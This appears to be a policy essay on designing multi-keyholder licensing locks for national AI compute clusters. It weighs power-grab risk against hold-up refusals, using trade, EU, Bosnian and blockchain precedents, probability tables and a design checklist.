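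A court reviewing refusals to license compute would face the same choice between two questions. If the founding treaty tells it to decide whether the holder is acting in bad faith, it would uphold a sincere refusal. If the treaty tells it to decide whether depending on the holder is dangerous, it would overturn every refusal, because anyone who needs a keyholder's signature depends on that keyholder. A drafter who writes only that the court may set aside refusals that "endanger national security" has chosen the second question, perhaps without noticing.

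The rulings came 26 and 30 weeks after Hegseth's announcement. With weekly licences, the chips would have stood idle for half a year before the first ruling.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had announced no decision by late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

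Anthropic's refusal was also much weaker than a keyholder's would be, because its limits were purely contractual. It could not see the department's prompts or shut down a deployed model, and by 1 May eight other technology companies had agreed to supply the department's classified systems. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* describes suppliers' lack of visibility as a general problem, since government contracts often forbid them to keep any data. A compute key would give its holders the power that Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking, so they should expect at least as fierce a response if they refuse.

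### The case for leverage

All four tests rest on the assumption that a key exists to stop a grab and that any other use is misuse. That assumption is wrong for an arrangement Aarne and Petrie describe. They list a mutual veto among the ways to keep one state from pulling far ahead in AI. Each bloc could disable much of the others' AI compute through operating licences or, more narrowly, could veto large new deployments and training runs that push the frontier. They don't expect blocs to use the veto regularly. Its purpose is to give lagging states "leverage to negotiate" for slower development or shared technology.

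They argue that a lead in AI could reinforce itself, because better AI speeds up the research that produces the next system. A state that is falling behind but still has a strong army may then feel pressure to use it while it can. A veto would give that state a less destructive way to be heard. Aarne and Petrie compare the arrangement to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in which states deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind it.

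Whether a refusal is justified depends on which risks the veto is meant to prevent. Suppose a lagging state refuses to license a huge training run until the leading state promises to share the model. If the veto exists to prevent one state from dominating others, the demand is tied to that risk. If it exists only to prevent a power grab within a country, the demand is a hold-up. Demanding a fishing quota would be a hold-up in either case. Founders should therefore write down which risks the veto covers, since a holder accused of hold-up will otherwise claim the broader purpose.

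There are two serious objections. The leading state would be giving up a great advantage, and Aarne and Petrie expect it to prefer a *sovereignty guarantee*. This is a narrower promise not to use AI to undermine other states' security, such as by neutralising their nuclear deterrents. They also think such a promise would be extremely hard to verify, and that a lagging state might be hopelessly behind by the time an unforeseen threat appeared.

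The other objection, which matters more for a lock meant to prevent power grabs, is that a veto holder entitled to sell its signature for technology can also sell it to someone plotting one. A president who wants to use the national cluster against the opposition could offer a lagging ally the model it has been asking for. If the ally signed in exchange, it would be using its leverage as intended, and the lock would fail to stop the president.

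This danger would be smaller if lagging states could veto only the use of research chips, and other keyholders, who could not ask for anything in return, licensed the rest. Aarne and Petrie also list ways to keep a balance without a veto, such as verified caps on the computation that goes into a model or an agreed duty to share leading models. Caps on computation would not restrict better algorithms, so a state with more research chips could still pull ahead.

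### Written reasons and deadlines

The mildest check on a refusal is to make the holder explain it. A scheme could require a signed statement within two days that names the risk, the evidence and what would remove the objection. The 17 former officials in the Anthropic case describe a similar standard for the government, which they say should identify the threat, weigh the consequences and consider alternatives before it acts. A holder whose real aim was an unrelated concession, such as a fishing quota, would have to lie in writing, which some governments would be reluctant to do.

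The plotters would also read the holder's statement and learn what the holder knows and perhaps who told the holder. If a refusal without valid reasons had no effect, they could also attack whoever decides which reasons are valid.

Deadlines deal with holders who stall, but their effect depends on what happens when time runs out. Suppose a 3-of-5 rule counts a holder that hasn't answered within a week as having signed. A president who controls two of the keys then needs only one other holder to miss the deadline. He doesn't have to threaten anyone, because his troops can keep a refusal from reaching the chips, just as they could block a stop order. If they cut all outside lines, the other three holders count as having signed, which gives him all five signatures.

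Petrie's expiring licences avoid this, but they let a holder stall without penalty. A middle course is for a missed deadline to return the chips to their baseline ruleset or send the dispute automatically to an arbitrator, rather than grant a licence. A holder that prefers not to take sides could sign an abstention, which the chips could count because, unlike silence, it can't be faked without the key.

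### How the veto moved in world trade disputes

Governments have been testing deadlines and reversed defaults in trade disputes since 1995. Before then, disputes fell under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO). Members adopted a dispute panel's ruling by consensus, so the losing member could block it.

The WTO's dispute rules, in force since 1 January 1995, reversed this. Article 16.4 requires members to adopt a panel report within 60 days of its circulation unless somebody appeals or they decide by consensus not to adopt it. Article 17.14 gives them 30 days for an appeal report. The winning member can block a consensus against the ruling, so one almost never forms. Adoption thus went from an n-of-n rule, which needs every member's approval, to a 1-of-n rule, which needs only one. Trade negotiators could accept that because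 adopting a tariff ruling does not give anyone control of a country, but the same change to a compute lock would let a single friendly holder unlock the compute for someone trying to seize power.

The reform left one veto in place, because members still appoint the Appellate Body's judges by consensus. Article 17 provides for seven judges, who serve four-year terms, renewable once, and three of them hear each case. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear new cases. Since then, a losing country has been able to keep a ruling from taking effect by appealing to an Appellate Body that cannot hear the case, much as it could by simply objecting before 1995.

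It is hard to tell whether the American refusal was justified or a hold-up. The United States gave its reasons publicly, and anyone could check some of them. Judges had overrun the 90-day limit on appeals and had kept working on cases after their terms ended. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision restating the limits that the United States said the judges had broken. The United States did not accept it, replying that repeating the rules would not explain why the judges had ignored them. It may have sincerely doubted that the draft would fix the problem, or it may have preferred a court that couldn't rule against it.

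Designers who plan to send disputed refusals to arbitration should expect a veto holder that can't block a ruling to try to block the appointment of arbitrators instead. Founders could name the arbitrators and several substitutes before the first chip ships, and let sitting arbitrators stay until their successors are appointed. But if arbitrators can stay indefinitely, parties have more reason to try to gain influence over them.

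If an arbitration ruling can replace any missing signature, a plotter who controls three of five arbitrators may not need the veto holders at all. It is safer to let a ruling waive one holder's signature for one licence and leave every other requirement in place. The European Union and other WTO members adopted another partial remedy in 2020 by setting up appeal arbitration among themselves. It binds only the countries that join, and the United States has not joined.

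### Outvoting a refuser: Hungary and the EU

Arbitration replaces a holder's judgement with a panel's, while a supermajority override lets the other holders outvote that holder. Suppose a lock has five holders and one of them, the ally, must always sign.

| Rule | Smallest group that can license a grab | Smallest group that can block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| Any three signatures, including the ally's | The ally and two others | The ally |
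| The same, or all four others without the ally | The ally and two others | The ally and one other |
| Any three signatures | Any three | Any three |

Under the middle rule, the ally can no longer hold everyone up alone, and seizing control without the ally still requires four signatures. But if the host government controls three of the four signatories and can bully the fourth, it can outvote the ally when the ally's refusal matters.

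Hungary's vetoes on aid to Ukraine show what happens without such an override. EU foreign policy needs unanimity, and in 2023 Hungary blocked €500 million from the European Peace Facility, a fund that repays members for weapons they give to Ukraine. It demanded that Ukraine take the Hungarian bank OTP off a list of "sponsors of war", a demand that had little to do with whether sending the weapons was wise. Ukraine suspended the listing that autumn, but Hungary kept blocking, and the money held up eventually reached about €6.6 billion.

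On 13 December 2023, the day before a summit on Ukraine, the European Commission found that Hungary had met its conditions on independent courts and let it claim up to about €10.2 billion in EU funds. At the summit, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine, then blocked a €50 billion aid package for the country. He lifted that veto on 1 February 2024 in return for a yearly debate and a possible review after two years. The Commission attributed its decision on the €10.2 billion to Hungary's court reforms, not to Ukraine. The European Parliament sued over the release, arguing that Hungary had not earned it. Outsiders can't prove that the release was linked to the summit, but the timing could encourage others to use vetoes as leverage.

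Other members then looked for legal routes around the veto. Sanctions on Russia need unanimous renewal every six months, which gave Hungary regular chances to threaten the freeze on about €210 billion of Russian central-bank assets. On 12 December 2025, the Council moved the freeze to Article 122 of the EU treaty, which covers economic emergencies and needs the support of only 55% of member states with 65% of the population. Hungary and Slovakia voted against, and Orbán called the step unlawful. A week later, leaders agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 through *enhanced cooperation*, in which a group of members goes ahead without the rest. Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia bore none of the cost. The plan still needed every member to approve a change to the EU's long-term budget rules.

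Each route has a counterpart for compute. Article 122 works like an emergency clause that lowers the number of signatures required. A plotter will always claim there is an emergency, so the host government should not be able to invoke the clause with only its own allies. Enhanced cooperation resembles a rule under which willing holders license only the chips that belong to their own group. A refuser then can't block the others, even if some of them attempt a power grab.

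### Replacing a holder, and Bosnia's two keys

The harshest remedy is to remove a holder that abuses its power. Under Article 7 of the EU's main treaty, the other members can suspend a state's voting rights if they unanimously find a serious and persistent breach of EU values. A rule like this lets a single ally of the accused block the penalty. The European Parliament began the process against Hungary in September 2018, and Poland's government at the time promised to veto any penalty.

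A looser rule for replacing holders helps plotters more than any other way of overriding a refusal, because a replacement lasts. If a holder refused a government over arrests, the government would call it a saboteur and propose a friendlier successor. This can happen fast when the user chooses its own suppliers. In the Pentagon dispute, Hegseth announced Anthropic's removal three days after their meeting and promised a "more patriotic service" in its place. Delaying the change for much longer than the licence period, while the old holder keeps its key, would slow a plotter. So would having someone outside the host country choose the successor.

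In Resolution 836 of 4 June 1993, the UN Security Council authorised air power to protect its "safe areas" in Bosnia. That August, NATO agreed that the first use would need the UN Secretary-General's approval. Air strikes then needed both organisations' consent, an arrangement known as the dual key. The fix was to keep both consent requirements but change who gave one of the consents.

The UN had a reason to refuse that concerned the mission itself, because its peacekeepers were scattered in small posts that Bosnian Serb forces could overrun. After NATO bombed ammunition stores near Pale on 25 and 26 May 1995, those forces took more than 300 peacekeepers hostage. In July they advanced on Srebrenica. According to the Secretary-General's 1999 report on the town's fall, UN commanders turned down several requests for air support, and NATO aircraft dropped only two bombs before the town fell on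 11 July. The attackers threatened to kill captured Dutch soldiers, and the UN and NATO called off further strikes. Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 men and boys in the following days.

In late July Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali passed the UN's key from civilian officials to the force's military commander, General Bernard Janvier. The UN also pulled its troops out of exposed positions, and the last British soldiers left the enclave of Goražde in late August. Janvier was away when a mortar attack on a Sarajevo market killed 43 people on 28 August, so his subordinate, General Rupert Smith, turned the UN's key. NATO's strikes began on 30 August and ended in September after 3,515 sorties, by NATO's count.

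The UN signed once its own people were out of reach, so its earlier refusals pass the test of whether a holder agrees when the risk is removed, but they were still disastrous. A third party had found that it could cause a refusal by threatening the holder, and plotters or a rival could do the same to anyone with a compute key. A holder with staff or soldiers in the host country is exposed in this way.

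Passing the key to an officer on the spot made it quicker to use, as the situation on 28 August required. Doing the same with a compute lock would help a plotter, because a general in the host's capital who can sign alone is much easier to reach than a council abroad.

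## A nine-key design tested against grabs and refusals

The nine-key design in this example is an invented illustration, not a published proposal. A democracy runs a one-gigawatt national AI cluster on weekly licences and divides the signing among these keyholders:

| Group | Keyholders |
|---|---|
| Executive | Defence ministry, regulator |
| Domestic checks | Legislative panel, court appointee, independent auditor |
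| Developer | The company that built the models on the cluster |
| Outside | Ally A, ally B, an international body |

The choice of holders follows a list in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* of those who should get access to an AI project's most powerful capabilities if the public does not. The list includes boards, auditors, regulators, legislators from several parties, foreign governments and international organisations. It also includes journalists and academics, who could not easily judge a classified workload every week. The list concerns access rather than signing power, but Forethought adds that projects using a lot of compute could require sign-off from more people.

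### Four rules for the same keys

| Rule | Smallest group that can license a grab | Smallest group that can block a licence |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | All nine | Any one holder |
| Any five | Any five, including five domestic holders | Any five |
| Any five, at least one of them outside | Four domestic holders and one outsider, or any other five with an outsider | The three outsiders |
| Any five, including the international body | The body and any four others | The body |

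The all-nine rule gives each of the nine holders a veto, and it is closest to the published multiparty control proposals that Ansari groups together.

Under the any-five rule, 126 sets of five holders can license the cluster. Only six are entirely domestic, but they matter more than their number suggests because a head of government could assemble any of them without foreign help. Requiring an outside signature removes just those six.

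### The chance that a licence fails

Assume, as in the five-key example, that each holder wrongly refuses a given licence with probability 0.1, independently of the others.

- Under the all-nine rule, a licence fails unless everybody signs. The chance is 1 − 0.9⁹ = 1 − 0.387 = 0.613, or about 61%.
- Under the any-five rule, it fails if five or more refuse. There are 126 ways to pick five refusers, 84 to pick six, 36 to pick seven, nine to pick eight and one to pick all nine. The chance is 126 × 0.1⁵ × 0.9⁴ + 84 × 0.1⁶ × 0.9³ + 36 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9² + 9 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9 + 0.1⁹ = 0.00089, or 0.09%.
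- If one of the five signatures must come from outside, the licence also fails when all three outsiders refuse, which has a chance of 0.1³ = 0.001. Simple addition would count some cases twice, namely those in which the three outsiders and at least two domestic holders refuse. Their chance is 0.00011, so the total is 0.00089 + 0.00100 − 0.00011 = 0.00178, or 0.18%.
- If the international body must sign, the licence fails whenever the body refuses, and also when the body signs but five or more of the other eight refuse. The chance is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.00043 = 0.1004, or about 10%.

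With weekly licences, the all-nine rule would leave the cluster without permission for about 32 weeks a year. The any-five rule with an outside signature would fail about once in 11 years.

A higher threshold could also stop a plot that uses only the six domestic keys, but it would have to require at least seven signatures. A 7-of-9 rule fails 5.3% of the time, about 30 times as often as the rule that requires one outside signature. The higher threshold does protect better against a plotter who controls only some of the domestic keys. With four of them, the plotter would need all three outside keys instead of one.

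Blockchain engineers have worked through a similar problem. A *rollup* is a network that processes transactions separately and records the results on Ethereum, and many rollups have a security council that can overrule the software. Buterin (2025), in *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, also gives each council member an independent 10% chance of failing. For a council of eight that needs six signatures, he wants at least three members from outside the organisation that runs the network, which is enough to block a decision. By that standard, a nine-key lock with a plain any-five rule needs five outside keys. This design has three, but makes up for the shortage by requiring an outside signature.

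### When the outsiders vote together

Buterin warns that council members are not really independent, since they might collude, or someone might coerce or hack them all in the same way. Suppose the two allies and the international body always vote as a bloc, which wrongly refuses with probability 0.1, while the six domestic holders remain independent.

Under the all-nine rule there are now seven separate decisions, so the chance of failure is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52%. The any-five rule tolerates four refusals. A refusal by the bloc counts as three, so two domestic refusals would then stop the licence. The chance of that is 0.1 × 0.114, or about 1.1%, and the other routes to failure add almost nothing. Under the two remaining rules, the bloc's refusal stops the licence by itself.

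| Rule | Independent holders | Outsiders as one bloc |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 61% | 52% |
| Any five | 0.09% | 1.1% |
| Any five, at least one of them outside | 0.18% | 10% |
| Any five, including the international body | 10% | 10% |

If all the outsiders vote together, the outside-signature rule goes from one failure in 11 years to about five a year. Whether they vote together matters far more than whether each refuses 10% or 8% of the time. A full bloc is an extreme assumption, though. If only the two allies vote together and the international body decides for itself, the failure rate is 1.2%.

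A bloc does have one advantage in giving a plotter fewer chances to win over an outsider. A plotter who controls every domestic key needs only one outsider to give in. If three outsiders decide independently and each has a 10% chance of giving in, the plotter succeeds 27% of the time, compared with 10% against a bloc that is as likely to give in as each of them.

The four tests that follow all use the rule of any five signatures with at least one from outside.

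### An executive captures the domestic keys

The executive already controls the defence ministry's key and may soon control the regulator's. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court let presidents dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that the 6–3 ruling overturned a 91-year-old precedent. The court protected the Federal Reserve on the same day, but a new agency with a compute key might not get the same protection. If the independent auditor also sits in the executive branch, its key is equally exposed to presidential control.

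A court appointee is safe only if the courts also control dismissals. In February 2026 judges chose Donald Kinsella as US attorney for northern New York, and the Justice Department fired him in less than a day, AP (2026) reported. According to ABA Journal's *DOJ fires US attorney hours after judges appoint him*, James Hundley, whom judges had picked for the eastern district of Virginia, was fired after about two hours. US attorneys prosecute on behalf of the executive, so neither case shows that a president could remove a judge, but both suggest giving the key to someone who works inside the court system.

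The executive doesn't gain a signature by dismissing a key holder unless it also gets the old key or chooses the successor. If it does this with the regulator, the auditor and the court appointee, and the developer gives in to pressure over its government contracts, the executive has five keys. Under the plain any-five rule that would be enough, even if the legislative panel refused to sign.

Under the outside-signature rule, the plotters still need one more key, and on the figures above they have a 27% chance of persuading an outsider to supply it. That is too high for the event the lock is meant to prevent. Requiring two outside signatures would cut the chance to 2.8%, but any two outsiders could then block a licence. The chance that a harmless licence fails would rise from 0.18% to 2.8%, or three failures every two years.

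Varying the requirement by what the licence covers could soften this trade. LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress designate "Protected Use Cases" in government, prohibit AI there by default, and vote on detailed proposals from the president for exceptions. The lock could use the same categories, requiring two outside signatures for policing, intelligence and military workloads and one for tax processing or drug research. The extra stoppages would then affect only the workloads that a plotter is most likely to want. This would require licences that name a workload, which nobody has yet built, and inspections that could catch a surveillance job labelled as tax processing.

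A plotter may also get keys without dismissing anyone. In March 2022 attackers stole 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token pegged to the dollar, from the Ronin network, where any five of nine keys could approve a withdrawal. According to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), the company Sky Mavis held four of the keys. A separate organisation, Axie DAO, held another and had let Sky Mavis sign for it during a busy period in late 2021. The arrangement ended that December, but nobody revoked the permission, so whoever broke into Sky Mavis could obtain five signatures. Ronin discovered the theft six days later, when a user could not make a withdrawal.

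Ronin blamed the theft on having too few keyholders. But the same break-in would have failed if nine separate parties had each held one key, so shared custody seems the better explanation. Ronin had set the threshold at five because some of the computers holding keys lagged behind the network. It raised the threshold to eight after the theft. Under the 10% assumption, an 8-of-9 rule makes 23% of licences fail.

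The outsiders should therefore watch for dismissals of domestic holders, posts left to acting officials, and arrangements that let one office sign for another. A proposal to change the list of keyholders is the most serious warning sign. That change should need seven signatures, two of them from outside, so that six captured domestic keys and one outside accomplice are not enough.

Buterin suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by a week or two to give the others time to react. The same power over changes to the list would suit a compute lock. Delaying those changes leaves the chips running, so a holder could hardly use the delay to extract payment.

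For this test, the chips must stop or fall back to a small baseline ruleset by default when the licence runs out, and the six domestic holders acting alone must not be able to use any override.

### The allies demand trade terms

Hungary recently showed how an ally can use its consent this way. Orbán had endorsed the EU's €90 billion loan to Ukraine, and Hungary was exempt from its costs. In February 2026 his government announced that it would block the loan until Russian oil flowed again through the damaged Druzhba pipeline (Spike, 2026, *Hungary says it will block the EU’s $106 billion loan to Ukraine*). It could do this because the loan depended on a change to the budget rules that still needed unanimous approval.

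The two-month impasse ended on 23 April, two days after Ukraine announced that it had repaired the pipeline (Liboreiro, 2026, *EU approves €90 billion loan for Ukraine after Hungary lifts controversial veto*). By then Orbán had lost an election to Péter Magyar. OSW (2026), a Warsaw think tank, considers Ukraine's restoration of the oil supply a gesture to Magyar's incoming government. The EU therefore can't be sure whether the oil or the election ended the veto, so it doesn't know whether waiting would have been enough.

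If allies A and B together refuse to license the cluster until the host country cuts its tariffs, the chips keep running as long as the international body and four of the six domestic holders sign. If each of those seven independently has a 10% chance of refusing, a licence fails about 11% of the time. Nearly all of that risk comes from the international body, which now in effect has a veto, although the rule doesn't explicitly give it one. It could also demand something in return for signing. If the allies are its main funders, it may refuse along with them, which would stop the cluster.

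A trade demand is usually easy to recognise, because the holder has to state it to get what it wants. Hungary stated its demand in public. A less clear sign of hold-up is a refusal that covers every workload, including ones the same ally approved a month earlier. It also helps to check the ally's election calendar, since Orbán made the pipeline a theme of his re-election campaign.

Adding a tenth key, held by an outsider with no stake in the dispute, such as a country that trades little with either ally, cuts the chance of a failed licence during the allies' refusal from 11% to 1.4% if the rule still requires five signatures. But a plotter with every domestic key then has four outsiders to try instead of three, which raises the chance of finding an accomplice from 27% to 34%.

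Other repairs reduce what the allies can gain by refusing. Civil jobs that the holders approved permanently could keep running under the baseline. Outside arbitrators could supply one missing outside signature for a single named civil workload, but not for policing or military work. The host government should have no part in choosing the arbitrators.

The founders also need to find every other step that requires the same ally's consent. An ally that can't stop a licence may still be able to block the scheme's budget or the next update to the chips' rules, just as Hungary could still block the loan despite being exempt from it.

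### The international body deadlocks

In this case the body doesn't sign because its members can't agree on whether to, not because it wants a concession. This has the same effect on the lock as one refusal. The cluster then needs five signatures from the other eight holders, including at least one ally, and the chance of a failed licence rises from 0.18% to 1.4%.

Less visibly, the deadlock lets the two allies together block every licence. A rival state with a seat in the body could cause the deadlock on purpose and then turn to the allies. Two warning signs are repeated unexplained abstentions and a director's post that stays vacant because the members keep rejecting candidates.

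The founding treaty could name another outside holder as a substitute. Its signature would count once the body had failed to sign two licences in a row, and only until the body signed again. The host government should have no say in choosing the substitute, since plotters might otherwise arrange a deadlock to bring in a friendly one.

Rollups offer another idea, with limits. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework*, a rating scheme, gives its middle grade only to rollups in which somebody would have to compromise at least 75% of the council to block a valid withdrawal indefinitely or to force through an invalid one. For a council of eight, both would take six members. No k-of-n licensing rule can do this, because with eight keys the number needed to approve a job and the number needed to block it always add up to nine. A rollup can, because software checks ordinary withdrawals without any signatures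 and the council acts only to overrule it. Chips could do the same for baseline jobs, but not for anything else, because software can't judge whether a large new workload serves a grab.

L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed that the rating site's standard should hold even if the council were permanently inactive. One reply objected that this would require young projects to be fully self-sufficient too early. A compute lock can't meet this test for frontier training, and shouldn't be designed to, because a plotter could make the holders inactive by arresting them. It should meet the test for hospitals and power grids.

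L2BEAT also describes two fixes for networks that a small group can pause. Either a minority of the council can end the pause, or the pause expires automatically. Both are safe for the baseline jobs, which are supposed to run whether or not the holders approve. If the fixes covered the whole cluster, plotters could restart it with signatures from a few allies or by waiting.

### A legislative faction refuses on party grounds

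Suppose the opposition controls the legislative panel and withholds its signature until election day to embarrass the government. By itself, this raises the chance of a failed licence only from 0.18% to 0.56%, so the opposition has no reason to expect any concession.

The result changes if the party influences more than one key. Suppose the legislature also appoints the auditor and confirms the court appointee, and both follow the party. Three keys are then missing, and the cluster needs five signatures from the remaining six holders. If two or more of those six refuse, which happens 11% of the time, the cluster stops. Designers who want independent domestic checks should therefore have different institutions appoint the domestic key holders, at different points in the electoral cycle.

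The clearest sign of a party motive is a panel that splits exactly along party lines over workloads it used to approve unanimously. Refusals that begin when the election campaign does also suggest a party motive. Neither sign proves bad faith, because a government is also more likely to misuse a cluster against its opponents just before an election.

The panel may also sign everything if the president's own party controls it, which would make its key easy for plotters to obtain. Forethought notes in its policy ideas on government AI that a Congress under the other party's control has more incentive to oversee the president. If the panel's voting rule requires support from members of at least two parties, the governing party can't deliver the signature alone. The panel will refuse more often, but the lock can easily open without this key, so the extra refusals do little harm.

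Legislators could also decide less often. Under LawAI's proposal, they would vote once on each protected use, based on a description of the system, its guardrails and its authorised users. The panel would then check only whether each week's jobs fit the statute, so a faction would have one occasion for a party fight over each use instead of 52 a year. Because the proposal prohibits protected uses by default, a faction strong enough to stop a bill could still keep a use off the cluster indefinitely. That seems acceptable for new police or military uses, but it is why ordinary civil work should stay out of the protected category.

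This refusal needs no override because five other holders can already license the cluster without the panel. An override of the panel would mainly help a government that wanted to remove a legislative check.

### A checklist for any proposed composition

1. For each key, find out who can dismiss the holder and who chooses the successor. Treat all the keys that one person can refill as a single key.
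2. Trace delegations, shared signing software and shared premises. Revoke every old permission to sign for somebody else, and check again each year.
3. List the groups that might join a grab together and the groups that might refuse together. If one group from each list covers all the holders between them, no authorisation rule will work, and the design needs another independent holder.
4. Count the smallest group that can license a grab and the smallest that can block a licence. Repeat the count with one key lost, and again with one holder in permanent deadlock. Look for a veto that appears only in the later counts.
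5. Calculate how often a harmless licence would fail if every holder decided independently, and then with the likeliest bloc voting together. If the second figure is many times the first, adding holders inside the bloc won't help.
6. Assume that the host government has every domestic key. Work out how many outsiders it still needs and what it could offer or threaten each of them.
7. Find every other decision that needs the same parties' consent, such as budgets, rule updates, appointments of arbitrators and changes to the list of keys. Each one may contain a veto that the licensing rule was designed to avoid.
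8. Ask what the chips would do if every holder fell silent tomorrow. Essential civil services should continue, and a plotter's largest jobs should not.
9. Establish what one refusal covers: a single job, one cluster or every locked chip. Then compare what it costs the refuser with what it costs everybody else.
10. Find the smallest group that can override a refusal or replace a holder. If the host government could assemble that group alone, the override is a way to carry out a grab.
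11. Check that holders see enough of each workload to judge it, and that something rewards them for judging accurately. Sastry and colleagues ask for both, and a holder who bears no cost for a bad refusal or a careless signature has neither a reason to look closely nor a reason to be fair.
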